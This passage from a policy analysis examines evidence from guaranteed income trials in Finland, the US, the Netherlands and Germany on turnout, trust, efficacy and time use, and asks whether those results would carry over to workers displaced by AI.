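Money could help people learn more about politics by giving them time, but the Americans gained little extra time, and in Brazil only better-educated workers used their time on unemployment benefits for political activity. Time may be of little use to someone who does not know where to start or has nobody to talk to about politics. One precedent, the GI Bill, suggests that paying for education works better. It funded schooling for American veterans after the Second World War and, according to research by Suzanne Mettler that Hirvonen and colleagues cite, had a lasting effect on their participation in public life beyond voting, mostly among veterans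 from middling backgrounds. Those from the poorest families had too little early contact with civic life for the program to make up for it.

Disillusion depends more on what people think of government than on the amount of money. Several interviewees compared the study's payments, which arrived on the third Wednesday of every month, with public benefits for which they repeatedly had to prove they still qualified. Some doubted that a government could run the payments as well as the study did. A public program might reduce their disillusion if it ran smoothly, but delays and errors could confirm it.

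Even people with the time and confidence to take part in politics would have to choose AI over other concerns. When interviewers asked which policies would help most, participants put cheaper housing, health care and education ahead of cash. Displaced workers may feel more strongly about AI than these participants did, but many would probably focus any new political effort on their own living costs first.

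### Feeling able to act

The Finnish experiment produced the clearest gain in efficacy. In a telephone survey near the end of the payments, recipients overall rated their ability to influence social issues 0.23 standard deviations higher than controls did. This modest but noticeable difference would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile.

The figure may be too high. Only 28% of the recipients and 20% of the controls approached answered the phone survey, and people who felt ignored by society may have been less likely to respond. When Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the whole experimental population on characteristics such as age and schooling, the gain among marginal voters was no longer distinguishable from zero. Reweighting cannot correct for attitudes that made people more or less willing to answer.

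Some recipients may also have said they had a chance to influence social issues because they were in a famous experiment. That effect would not carry over to a permanent program with millions of recipients.

Even if people did feel more influential, nobody can say whether that led them to act between elections. The survey was separate from the voting records, so researchers could not check whether the people who felt more influential were the ones who voted. Hirvonen and colleagues also had no data on political interest or knowledge. Turnout did not rise among the unlikely voters who felt more influential. The American welfare clients whom Joe Soss interviewed were confident but doubted anyone would listen.

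The survey evidence that Alaska's dividend reduces apathy also concerns voting, and a less apathetic voter may still never attend a public hearing. Political arguments over a payment might also increase attention to that payment but not to other issues, including AI.

People who feel able to act may still need an occasion to do so, and many wait to be asked. In *Countering capture in local politics*, Incerti tested this with 19,951 renter households, emailing a random selection to encourage them to comment at city council meetings in support of new housing. Opening a message about the downsides of staying out of local politics raised the share of people who commented by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 more commenters per 1,000 people who opened it. Unlike a monthly payment or a general sense of influence, the emails asked people to take a specific action on a specific issue.

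This fits the case of the OpenResearch recipient who started going to political events after making a politically active friend. It also suggests a better test of the resource model. Researchers could invite recipients and controls to the same public hearing and count who came. If money and time help people to act, a larger share of recipients than controls should attend, even if few would have looked for a hearing on their own.

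### Trials that did not ask

Researchers have published almost nothing on whether recipients in the other American pilots contacted officials, went to meetings or followed the news. This gap is especially unfortunate because many of these pilots paid people in a single city or county, where recipients could attend council meetings and organize together.

Two local government pilots, the Chicago Resilient Communities Pilot and the Cook County Promise Pilot, will add a little evidence. The OpenResearch team planned to combine its results with theirs, using questions that all three studies asked. Only two questions in its political plan are shared, one about John Roberts and one asking participants to rate the state governor, and neither measures what participants did. OpenResearch has also released three years of survey data, according to its *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*,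 so other researchers may be able to look for the few participants who became much more active.

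## Trust in institutions and in other people

In interviews, unemployed Finns on the basic income reported more trust in parliament, politicians and other people than the control group did. In the OpenResearch study, $1,000 a month changed neither trust in government nor support for democracy. The two trials may have had the same small effect on turnout, but their effects on trust probably differed. Whether more trust would help the public hold powerful bodies to account depends partly on whom people come to trust and why.

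### Trust and the reasons for it

Trusting each other helps people act together. Someone who expects others to do their part is more likely to sign a neighbor's petition or help organize a meeting. Trust in institutions has a less predictable effect, because it can also lead people to check on those institutions less.

Trust in institutions or in other people is warranted when it matches how they actually behave. Suppose one city agency publishes accurate safety reports and another hides its failures. A resident whose trust in both rises from 5 to 6 out of 10 is no better at telling the agencies apart. A resident who goes from rating both at 5 to giving the honest agency 8 and the other 2 has the same average as before, and now knows where to direct pressure. Good information can produce the second change, but a monthly payment gives people no information about either agency unless one of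 them pays it. Surveys of recipients record only the ratings, so they can't show whether a higher average is warranted.

### The Finnish survey

Between October and December 2018, the last three months of the payments, interviewers telephoned all 2,000 recipients and 5,000 randomly chosen members of the control group. They asked people to rate their trust in institutions and in other people from 0 to 10. Hirvonen and colleagues converted the answers into standard deviations and split respondents by their predicted chance of voting. The table gives the difference between recipients and controls, with the standard error in brackets.

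| Trust in | Everyone | Least likely to vote (quarter) | Middle half | Most likely to vote (quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | +0.17 (0.05) | +0.28 (0.12) | +0.21 (0.07) | −0.06 (0.09) |
| Other people | +0.18 (0.05) | +0.27 (0.11) | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.06 (0.09) |
| Politicians | +0.16 (0.05) | +0.18 (0.11) | +0.23 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.10) |

A gain of 0.17 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 57th percentile. The gains were among people less likely to vote, who had also started with less trust. The difference between the middle half and the likely voters is statistically significant for trust in parliament, but the differences between the groups in trust in other people could be due to chance.

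In the control group, marginal voters' trust in parliament was 0.47 standard deviations below that of likely voters, and the payment closed less than half of that gap. Hirvonen and colleagues overstate this a little when they write that the payment brought marginal voters' trust near the level of likely voters.

Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, had already published results from the same interviews. Kela's *The Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018 in Finland* names Olli Kangas, of the University of Turku, as scientific director of the official evaluation. Fortune (2019) reported preliminary average trust scores out of 10. Recipients' trust in other people averaged 6.8, compared with 6.3 in the control group. Their trust in politicians and parties averaged 4.5, compared with 4.0, and their trust in the courts and police averaged 7.2, compared with 6.9.

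Kangas, Niemelä and Ylikännö (2019), in *All you need is trust! Results from the Finnish basic income experiment*, adjusted the comparisons for age, gender, education and household size. The statistical significance of the gap in trust in the courts and police almost disappeared, but the gaps for political institutions, the social security system and other people remained. They call their results indicative, not proof of cause and effect, because so few people answered the survey.

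### Who answered the telephone

Only 28% of recipients and 20% of controls answered the survey. The gap is a particular problem because the payment may have made some people more willing to talk to researchers, and those people may also have been more trusting.

By a rough calculation, more than a quarter of the recipients who answered the survey would not have done so without the payment, assuming it discouraged nobody from answering. These extra respondents would have had to be about 0.6 standard deviations more trusting than the other recipients who answered to produce the whole gain in trust in parliament. In the control group, the gap in trust between the people most and least likely to vote was about 0.75 standard deviations. The extra respondents could therefore easily explain part of the gain, but they would have to be very unusual to explain all of it.

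Hirvonen and colleagues also reweighted these answers using entropy balancing, which gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Among marginal voters, the gains in trust in parliament and in politicians remained statistically significant after reweighting, but the gain in trust in other people did not.

If distrustful electricians in their thirties do not answer the survey, giving more weight to the trusting ones who do makes the sample look representative without making it more accurate. *Increased Trust in the Finnish UBI Experiment* (Alonso de Andrade, Ylikännö and Kangas, 2021) makes the same point about its own weights. The researchers had no survey from before the payments, which would have shown whether the two groups of respondents started out equally trusting.

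### Why a basic income might build trust

Kangas and colleagues favor an explanation based on reciprocity. A government that pays people without checking on them shows that it trusts them, and they begin to trust it in return. The government also becomes more predictable, because recipients know the money will arrive and do not depend on a caseworker's decision.

Why this should affect trust in strangers is less obvious. Alonso de Andrade and colleagues draw on an argument by the political scientists Staffan Kumlin and Bo Rothstein. People may judge others by the officials they deal with, so an unfair caseworker makes people in general seem less trustworthy. People who have to hide something to get a benefit may also assume that everyone else does the same.

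To test these ideas, Alonso de Andrade and colleagues used a question about whether people had experienced too much bureaucracy when applying for benefits in the past two years. Recipients of the basic income complained of this less often than controls. Respondents who complained had less trust in both the social security system and other people. Drawing benefits that require proof of need or a job search was linked to lower trust in other people, but not in the social security system. The researchers suggest that claimants may feel ashamed of needing help even when the office treats them fairly.

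Those links are correlations, because bad experiences with an office were not randomly assigned. Households that need last-resort assistance may have had other reasons to become wary of people. The Finnish payment also simplified benefits less than the name "basic income" suggests. Among recipients whose households also drew both unemployment benefits and social assistance, 73% complained of too much bureaucracy, the highest share of any group of recipients. For them, the basic income may have just added another payment to a complicated set.

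The pattern of gains also fits reciprocity imperfectly. If people were responding to better treatment by the benefits system, their trust in it should have risen most. Recipients rated their trust in it at 6.65 out of 10 and controls at 6.36, a gap of 0.29. The gap for trust in other people in the same analysis was 0.34, and the preliminary gap for politicians and parties was 0.5. Such an even rise could come from a general improvement in how recipients saw the world, or from the recipients who answered the telephone survey being more trusting to begin with.

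### A Dutch trial with no basic income

An experiment in the Dutch city of Nijmegen tested reciprocity more directly because it changed the rules of a benefit far more than its amount. It ran from December 2017 to January 2020 among people on social assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort. Recipients normally have to look for work and accept any job, and they face fines if they don't. Researchers randomly divided 339 volunteers into three groups. One had no duty to seek work, another received coaching toward goals its members chose, and the control group stayed under the ordinary rules. The first two groups could also keep more of any earnings.

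Interviewers asked about trust before the experiment started and again about a year later. On a scale from 1 to 4, average trust in the city government rose from 2.98 to 3.12 in the exempted group and from 3.11 to 3.26 in the coached group, while the control group stayed at about 2.9. After adjusting for starting levels and background, the gains over the control group were 0.21 points in the exempted group and 0.26 in the coached group, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Trust in national politics and trust in other people did not change detectably in either group.

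Trust in the city, which ran the scheme, rose as reciprocity predicts, and satisfaction with the rules accounted for part of the gain in the exempted group. The trial found no wider effect, but this is much weaker evidence because only about 250 people answered both surveys. It could have missed gains in national and interpersonal trust as large as those in Finland.

The Dutch researchers did not use a later survey from the end of the experiment. By then, more than half of the exempted group were worried about going back to the old rules, which might have undone the trust the scheme had created. Finnish interviewers asked their questions near the end of their experiment too, when recipients knew the payments were about to stop. If the prospect of losing a benefit reduces trust, a permanent program might increase trust more than the Finnish survey suggests.

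In poorer countries, too, Kosec and Mo (2026) argue that cash transfers influence how people judge the support they get from government.

### No change in the American trial

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments did not change trust in government, political polarization or support for democracy. Participants' party loyalties and views on policy also stayed much the same. OpenResearch interprets this as a sign that people form many of their political beliefs early in life and keep them when their circumstances change.

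The American study's result on trust is stronger evidence against an effect than its result on voting. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, the standard error of a difference in average ratings is about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment. An estimate near zero would rule out a gain of more than about 0.08, which is less than half the Finnish gain in trust in parliament. If the American estimate was exactly zero and the true effects were the same in both countries, the trials' estimates would differ this much by chance less than 1% of the time. The American surveys also reached nearly all participants.

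Bias in who answered could explain some of the difference between the countries. The source of the money and the removal of job-search duties could also explain some of it, along with part of the difference in turnout. The Dutch result supports this second explanation, since people there came to trust the government that had changed how it treated them, even with little or no extra money. OpenResearch's recipients had no new experience of government.

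There is also some evidence from the United States that people who received $1,000 a month without conditions came to see work as more important for individuals and society and, if anything, became slightly more inclined to see it as a requirement for access to government programs. This fits poorly with the idea that people who are trusted become more trusting.

### Warmer feelings and mood misattribution

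The payments produced a few small changes in how recipients felt about other people and politicians. On a "feelings thermometer" from 0 to 100, recipients rated both their own racial group and other racial groups about two points warmer than controls did. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 0.08 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Because both ratings rose by a similar amount, the payments do not seem to have reduced any preference for one's own group.

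Recipients also viewed their state's governor more favorably, although the governors had not paid for the transfers. OpenResearch suggests mood misattribution as the explanation. People often judge things by how they feel without noticing that the feeling has another cause. A woman who is relieved that she can pay the rent may rate the governor higher because she is in a good mood during the interview. The same mood would slightly raise her ratings of everyone else on the list.

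Mood explains the racial ratings better than the governors' ratings. Favorability rose more in Illinois, which had a Democratic governor, than in Texas, which had a Republican one, but a good mood should help a governor of either party. Some recipients may have associated the cash with Democratic politics even though a charity sent it. The early benefit to recipients' mental health had also mostly faded by the second year, so there may have been little good mood left to affect the ratings. The effect on governors could be partly due to chance, since participants rated several politicians.

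If mood misattribution is real, it is a minor problem for accountability, because the change was small and recipients did not become detectably more likely to vote.

### More trust and less checking

Trust could make people either more or less likely to check on officials. Suppose a person is deciding whether to look into something an agency has done. Let *p* be how likely they think it is that something is wrong, *r* the chance that a complaint would get it fixed, *L* the harm that fixing it would prevent, and *c* the cost in time and effort. It is worth checking if

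*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Believing that officials are honest lowers *p*, and believing that they respond to complaints raises *r*. If trust cuts *p* from 40% to 30% and raises *r* from 10% to 15%, *p* × *r* rises from 4% to 4.5%, so checking becomes more worthwhile. If trust raises *r* only to 12%, *p* × *r* falls to 3.6%, so checking becomes less worthwhile. Few people calculate this, but the example shows why a single question about trust cannot predict whether they will check. Hirvonen and colleagues use trust in politicians to measure external efficacy, which corresponds to *r*, but a respondent could also rate politicians highly because they seem honest and need no watching.

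Evidence on whether trust increases political participation is mixed. Places with more trust tend to have higher turnout, but Hirvonen and colleagues note that individuals who trust other people more do not reliably vote more once researchers account for other differences. Findings on trust in government are also mixed. In Finland, trust in parliament rose among the people least likely to vote, but their turnout did not.

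Cao and Athey's experiment in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* suggests that trust and participation should not be treated as a single outcome. Half of the voters received a quiz question, with a chance to win a $20 gift card, to encourage them to read carefully a message that both parties oversee the count. The share who fully trusted the results rose by about five percentage points. But turnout in official records was 58.5% in this group and 60.0% in the control group, a fall of 1.4 points after adjustment.

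Turnout fell mainly among Republicans who did not see the Democrats as a serious threat. Of these moderates, 59.5% voted after reading the message, compared with 66.1% in the control group. Republicans who felt more threatened voted at almost the same rate in both groups, and after adjustment the message had no effect on everyone else.

About 12% of the people assigned to the message did not finish the survey, compared with under 1% of the control group. This difference could distort the result on trust, although the gain held up when Cao and Athey allowed for extreme differences between those who finished and those who did not. It should matter less for turnout, because the voting records compared cover about 6,800 people in each group. The overall fall in turnout only just reaches statistical significance, and the much larger fall among moderates comes from splitting the sample, which makes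 chance findings more likely.

The message was accurate, and election officials had checked its wording, so voters who came to trust the count had good reason to. Some of them still became less likely to vote, so even well-founded trust can make people less active.

It is harder to say that they became less vigilant. Voting does not check whether officials count the ballots honestly, and Cao and Athey did not measure whether people paid less attention to how the election was run. The message also increased the share of moderate Republicans who expected their party to win and did not vote, so some may have stayed home because they felt sure of the result. In a later pilot, the same message reduced Republicans' dislike of Democrats by about six points out of 100. Fear of the other side may have motivated these voters to vote.

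People who watch an institution mainly out of fear may stop watching when the fear fades. If the institution behaved well partly because people were watching, it may then behave worse.

Interpersonal trust is less likely than trust in institutions to weaken public scrutiny, since trusting a neighbor does not make anyone less suspicious of a minister or a company. It would probably also help people organize, which makes it more useful for scrutiny. But in Finland, the gain in interpersonal trust was the one that did not hold up after reweighting among marginal voters, and the Dutch trial was too small to show whether there was an effect.

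Future trials could learn more about institutional trust by asking participants separately whether officials are honest and whether they respond to complaints. Researchers could also show recipients and controls the published records of a reliable agency and an unreliable one, and compare how well each group tells them apart. Recipients who had become better informed would trust the reliable agency more and the unreliable one less, while those who were only in a better mood would trust both more.

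## What recipients do with their time

In the OpenResearch study, recipients of $1,000 a month worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group and used most of that time for leisure. They did not volunteer or go to meetings detectably more. But someone who loses a full-time job gains 35 to 40 free hours a week, so the trial is weak evidence about how displaced workers would spend their time. People without paid work are a closer comparison, and in studies of them, most free time also went to things other than civic life.

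### How researchers measure time

People asked how many hours they volunteered last month are partly guessing, and they may round up time spent on activities they are proud of. A time diary reduces this problem because it covers all 24 hours of a day, so an extra hour reported for one activity has to come out of another.

Vivalt and colleagues used both time diaries and surveys. Participants recorded their activities in 15-minute steps on a calendar in a phone app. Each month the researchers asked for diaries for one randomly chosen weekday and one weekend day, and paid $5 per diary. From May 2021 they asked for diaries in only seven months of the year, to lighten the burden. In separate surveys, modeled on the US government's American Time Use Survey, participants estimated how much time they typically spent on each of about 20 activities.

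Participants could record two activities at once, and the researchers split the time equally between them. An hour spent listening to a council meeting while cooking would count as half an hour of each. The results were similar when the researchers counted both activities in full.

Diaries often miss rare activities. The app asked for about 24 weekday diaries over the three years of payments. If someone went to a council meeting one weekday evening a month, a meeting would fall on a diary day about once in that time, and almost a third of such people would never record one, even if they filled in every diary. The average across 1,000 recipients would still be unbiased, but noisy. The surveys avoid this problem but rely on memory.

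### Where the American recipients' hours went

Paid work fell by 1.4 hours a week according to the diaries, 1.3 according to the study's employment questions, and 1.5 according to the time-use surveys. This close agreement is reassuring, but the estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 hours for the 1.3-hour figure.

Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, travel other than commuting, and a mixed category of "other activities", which rose by about six minutes a day. Social and solitary leisure together made up the largest share, but neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of activities tested. In the third year, recipients had about 0.8 more hours of social leisure and 0.5 more hours of solitary leisure a week than the control group. The researchers had asked users of a forecasting website to predict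 the results, and the typical forecaster expected more than four extra hours of social leisure.

Time spent on childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement hardly changed, and the trial was precise enough to rule out even small increases. *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* (Landry, 2024) likewise found little evidence that cash led people in the American pilots to return to school. OpenResearch's recipients did not spend meaningfully more time with friends, children or partners. They spent a little less time with their bosses, but that result was not statistically significant after the correction.

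People gained this time very unevenly. Most of the fall in hours came from people leaving their main job or not having one, and little from people dropping a second job. By the researchers' preferred measure, the payments lowered the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. If 41 of the 1,000 recipients each gave up a 36-hour job and nobody else changed their hours, average hours would fall by about 1.5 a week, which is the whole effect. The survey data suggest a smaller fall in employment, of 2.3 points, along with shorter hours for some people who stayed in work. Under both estimates, a few dozen recipients probably gained most of a working week, while hundreds gained no time.

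The few dozen recipients who left jobs because of the money are the most like displaced workers, but the data do not show who they are. Some recipients would probably have left without the money, as some members of the control group did. OpenResearch found that single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, which freed only about 24 minutes a day, while other recipients showed no statistically significant change.

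### Volunteering and meetings

According to OpenResearch's *Study outcomes*, one of the study's questions was whether monthly cash changes the time people spend volunteering or in civic, political or religious groups. The diaries group these activities as "community engagement", while the surveys list volunteering, meetings and religion separately.

Volunteering, meetings and community engagement did not change by a statistically significant amount. Vivalt and colleagues chart the estimates without printing their sizes, but they give a q-value for each, which is roughly the share of false alarms to expect among results at least that strong. The q-value was 1 for both volunteering and meetings in the surveys, so there was no sign of an effect on either. The change in community engagement in the diaries was also far from significant.

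The increase in "other activities" could have included new civic activities, since participants used this category when nothing on the app's list fitted. The researchers had ChatGPT-4 sort the written descriptions into the existing categories where possible, and community engagement still showed no significant change.

This is good evidence that the payments did not cause a large rise in volunteering. It is much weaker evidence against a small rise, because most people do no volunteering in a given week. Suppose 5% of the control group volunteered for two hours a week and the payments raised that share to 6% among recipients. Local charities would have a fifth more volunteers, but the average recipient's volunteering would rise by only ten seconds a day, which no trial of this size could detect.

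### The German trial

A German trial paid people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from spring 2021. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients and about 140,000 private donors. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 recipients with a control group of 1,580. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when the trial began and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. About 94% were working.

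Recipients reported volunteering 1.33 hours a week, compared with 0.95 hours in the control group. The 0.38-hour difference would be a 40% increase, or about 20 extra hours a year. But the standard error was 0.26 hours, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.1 hours to a rise of 0.9, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. With 107 recipients, the trial was too small to reliably detect a rise of less than about 0.7 hours, or three-quarters of the control group's average.

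Recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends, which was the clearest gain. Taken alone, that difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.014). But Bohmann and colleagues asked about nine activities, and even if the payments had changed none of them, there would be roughly a 12% chance of at least one result this strong. Recipients also slept about 1.2 hours a week longer, or 2.5 hours longer when the researchers compared changes since the start of the trial. The smaller figure was not statistically significant.

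Participants estimated these hours themselves without keeping a diary, so the hours may not add up to a real week. Across the nine activities, recipients reported about 5.5 more hours a week than the control group. Yet *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found no significant cut in their working hours, so it is unclear where all of that time came from. Some of it may be counted twice, such as an evening with a partner and friends. Some may be overestimated, which is a particular risk with volunteering because people like to report it.

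The evidence that recipients gave away more money is stronger. They donated about €170 to charity every six months, compared with €73 in the control group, and gave family and friends about €457 more. When the researchers asked an open question at the end about how the payments had affected them, 63% of recipients mentioned donating or helping others financially. Donating takes a few minutes at any hour, whereas volunteering usually requires an organization, a place and a time.

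A pilot that paid $500 a month in Providence, Rhode Island, had more encouraging results. *The American Guaranteed Income Studies* describes participants spending the first six to nine months on immediate personal and financial needs. At 12 and 18 months, they were more involved in their children's schooling and in civic life. This order is plausible, since people may need to settle their bills before they take on other activities, but the account doesn't give the change in hours. The OpenResearch team gave the third year of its time-use data half the total weight in its averages, partly to catch effects that build up slowly, and still found no significant rise in time spent on civic activities.

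### What 73 hours a year can show

OpenResearch's recipients gained 1.4 hours a week, or 12 minutes a day. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* compares the gain to watching almost one film a week. Someone who loses a job of 35 to 40 hours a week gains 25 to 29 times as much time, before counting the commute.

Earlier trials freed more time, but still far less than losing a job does. *Design for "The causal effects of basic income"*, by Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, reviews estimates from the American negative income tax experiments. Married women with children cut their yearly hours by 17% to 21%, and men by 5% to 8%. The largest of these cuts would free about eight hours of a 40-hour week.

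Civic effects are almost impossible to detect when people gain little free time. If people spent 2% of any freed time volunteering, 1.4 extra hours a week would add less than two minutes of volunteering. An extra 40 hours would add 48 minutes, almost as much as the average person in the German control group already did. So a finding of no change among OpenResearch's recipients is compatible with a large rise in volunteering among people who lose a whole job.

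Multiplying the American results by 25 would also be a mistake. Recipients who worked less chose to do so, and presumably gave up the hours of work they valued least. Displaced workers lose all their hours, at a time their employer chooses. People may use a spare hour to rest, but few people need 40 more hours of it a week. Some of the remaining time could go to public life, or it could become hard to fill.

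### People with no paid work

In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied what Americans did with lost working hours. They used the American Time Use Survey from 2003 to 2010 to compare states where paid work fell by different amounts. About 30% of the lost hours went to housework and other unpaid work at home, about 50% to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and between 2% and 6% to looking for a job.

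If those shares held, someone who lost a 40-hour job would spend about 12 of the hours on work at home, 20 on leisure and one or two on job search, leaving six or seven for everything else, including childcare, education, health care and civic activity. Even a small part of that time would be a real gain for a local group. But the study covered whole states in a recession, including people who kept a job with shorter hours, and someone who has been out of work for a year may use the time quite differently.

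The classic study of long unemployment is *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel's account of an Austrian village that lost its factory. By the winter of 1931 most families had nobody in work. The researchers expected that people with so much free time might read more and get more involved in village life. They collected library records, newspaper subscriptions and club memberships, asked villagers to write down what they did each hour, and timed how fast people walked along the main street.

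Villagers did less of almost everything. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by about 60%, despite a reduced price for the unemployed, while a lighter and cheaper paper lost far fewer readers. Political organizations lost members. Men walked slowly and stopped often, and many could name only a few things they had done all day besides getting up, eating and going to bed. Women who had worked in the factory also had less money, but cooking, mending and childcare still structured their days.

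The Marienthal study gives reason to worry about free time after job loss, but it is not a fair test of free time with an income. The villagers were very poor, and their benefits were small and ran out. Officials could also stop the payments of people they caught doing casual work, which penalized activity. An unconditional payment would remove that threat and much of the hardship, but it would not bring back the factory or the routine that went with it. The study cannot separate the harm done by poverty from that done by empty days.

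### Retirement and volunteering

Retired people come closer to having both free time and a secure income. Most receive a regular pension without having to work, and most expected to stop working, so they could plan for it. If time and money were enough to make people active citizens, many more retirees would volunteer.

*Volunteering in the United States, 2015*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics report, found that about 24% of people aged 65 and over had volunteered in the past year, compared with 29% of those aged 35 to 44, who are often raising children and working full time. But older volunteers gave more hours, with a median of 94 a year against 52 for volunteers of all ages. Free time seems to let people who already volunteer do more of it, without drawing in many who don't. This evidence is only suggestive, because poor health keeps some older people at home and the survey compared different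 people instead of following the same ones into retirement. The pattern resembles the one in Brazil, where unemployment benefits raised political activity only among the better educated.

In the same survey, about 23% of unemployed people had volunteered, compared with 27% of people with jobs, even though unemployed people had more free time. Part-time workers volunteered most, at 31%, compared with 26% of full-time workers. Part-time workers differ in other ways, since many are students or parents with a partner's income.

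### From free time to civic time

People often start volunteering because somebody asks them. In the 2015 survey, about two in five volunteers had joined their main organization after being asked, usually by someone already in it. The emails that brought renters to city council meetings similarly gave people a specific thing to do. People who have lost a job meet fewer people who might ask them to volunteer, and guaranteed income payments don't come with such a request.

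People also do most of their volunteering through groups they belong to for other reasons. A third of American volunteers gave most of their hours to a religious organization, and a quarter to a school or youth group. A parent with a child on the football team already knows the coach, the other parents and the practice schedule, so it is easy to start helping. The German recipients' extra time with friends might eventually lead to something similar, but friends may also spend that time together without getting involved in any group.

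A schedule matters because free time is easy to lose without one, as the unemployed men of Marienthal found. Jahoda later argued that a job provides more than a wage. Bohmann and colleagues, drawing on that work, list what else it provides: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and activity. Civic groups can also provide some of these if they expect members at a set place and time. A volunteer with a regular Tuesday shift at a food bank has a reason to turn up even in a bad week, while someone who only intends to help can keep putting it off.

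## Do the trial results apply to workers displaced by AI?

Displaced workers would have far more free time than the people in the trials, and they would differ from them in other ways too. Anyone who uses the trials to predict how a guaranteed income would affect displaced workers' civic engagement is relying on an argument like this:

1. A guaranteed income had effect X on the civic engagement of the people who received it in the trials.
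2. Displaced workers on a guaranteed income would be like those people.
3. So a guaranteed income would have effect X on displaced workers.

If workers displaced by AI respond to payments as trial participants did, we would expect no detectable change in turnout based on the American trial and an increase of perhaps three percentage points based on the Finnish one. This argument is weakest in assuming that the two groups are alike, though a difference between them matters only if it changes how people respond to the money. Corinth and Mayhew doubt that a pilot run in ordinary times would show what people would do once AI had transformed the labor market. Their doubt is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the trials overstate or understate the effect.

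### Who receives the money

Households in the OpenResearch study had an average income of about $29,900 when they joined, and about a quarter of participants had a college degree. The Finnish participants had an average pretax income of about €10,700, according to Hirvonen and colleagues, and only a fifth had finished the type of high school that leads to university. The smaller American pilots mostly paid even poorer people. In the 30 randomized pilots that Corinth and Mayhew analyzed, household income averaged $19,242, and only about half of recipients had a job.

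A 45-year-old insurance analyst who loses her job to AI would be unusual in any of these samples. She has more schooling than most of the participants, and she probably votes in most elections already, so a payment could not raise her turnout much. The closest match in the Finnish data is the quarter of participants who were most likely to vote. They were 46 on average, 44% had finished that type of high school, and the payment had no detectable effect on their voting.

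The Finnish figures also show why a gain among unemployed people does not carry over directly to workers displaced by AI. In the districts with voting records, 63% of employed people voted in 2017, compared with 36% of the unemployed, a gap of 27 points. If all the unemployed received the payment, the average gain of 2.9 points would close about a tenth of that gap. The gain among marginal voters was 6.5 points, about a quarter of the gap, but only half of the unemployed were marginal voters, so their gain would raise turnout among the unemployed as a whole by about 3.3 points.

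Suppose that 1,000 displaced office workers include 700 likely voters, 200 marginal voters and 100 unlikely voters. If the payment raised turnout by 6.5 points among the marginal voters and did nothing for the others, it would add 13 votes, or 1.3 points. If the small and uncertain declines that Hirvonen and colleagues estimated for the other two groups were real, the net gain would be only about five votes. These workers also would not start 27 points behind, because job loss itself seems to lower adult turnout by three points at most. Most of the gap exists because people who become unemployed were already less likely to vote.

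This difference probably makes the effect on turnout smaller than in Finland, but it may make the effect on other political activity larger. In Brazil, unemployment benefits made only well-educated laid-off workers more likely to join a party or run for office, and many displaced office workers would be well educated.

Some people who lose work to AI will be early in their careers, however. The Economic Security Project cites payroll research that found employment has fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations such as customer service and software. A low-paid 25-year-old customer service worker is much like an OpenResearch participant, so the American result is a better guide to that worker than to the insurance analyst.

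### Adding to a wage and replacing one

Most trials give people cash on top of what they earn. In Corinth and Mayhew's 30 pilots, the payments averaged 40% of recipients' household income, ranging from 18% to 87%. For displaced workers, a guaranteed income replaces part of a lost wage. The table compares an average household in the OpenResearch study with a single worker who receives the same payment after losing a job that paid an assumed $5,000 a month. The comparison leaves out taxes, other benefits and the small fall in recipients' own earnings.

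| Monthly income | OpenResearch household | Displaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $2,490 | $5,000 |
| Other income afterward | $2,490 | $0 |
| Guaranteed income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total afterward | $3,490 | $1,000 |
| Change | Up 40% | Down 80% |

The same $1,000 gives the first household some spare money but leaves the displaced worker unable to pay an ordinary mortgage. Making the displaced worker 40% better off would take $7,000 a month.

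The trials could understate or overstate the effect on displaced workers, depending on the comparison. Trial researchers compare recipients with similar people who did not get the money. For displaced workers, that means comparing people who have $1,000 with people who have nothing or only short-term benefits. The payment may well do more for them than it did for OpenResearch's recipients, because $1,000 matters more to someone with no other income than to someone who already has $3,000. The Italian evidence that changes in income affect turnout most among the poor is consistent with this.

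A government that wants displaced workers to stay as civically active as they were will want to know how their activity compares with when they had jobs. Suppose a worker had an 80% chance of voting while employed, losing the job cut it to 77%, and the payment raised it to 78.5%. A trial would correctly show a gain of 1.5 percentage points, and a comparison with coworkers who kept their jobs would correctly show a loss of 1.5 points. No guaranteed income trial has made the second comparison, because none enrolled people as they lost their jobs. Even the Finnish participants had mostly been out of regular work for some time.

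According to the Economic Security Project, only a fraction of laid-off workers get severance pay, and most of them are higher earners. An office worker with severance and savings may not be short of money for months, so payments that start at the layoff might do little for civic engagement at first and more a year later.

### A known end date

OpenResearch's recipients knew their payments would stop after three years. Finland's payments lasted two years, and the ruling coalition's support for a basic income faded soon after the experiment began, so it became clear that there would be no extension. People who know the money will end have good reason to clear debts or build savings and change little else in their lives. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that the time limit may have weakened any effect of the extra income.

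Lasting payments would probably increase civic engagement more than the temporary payments in the trials. The payments in Alaska and Maricá, where turnout rose, had no planned end date, and the casino payments took years to affect voting among Cherokee children. But turnout did not rise in a sample of Swedish lottery winners, some of whom received monthly prizes for decades, so a lasting income may have to be public to have this effect.

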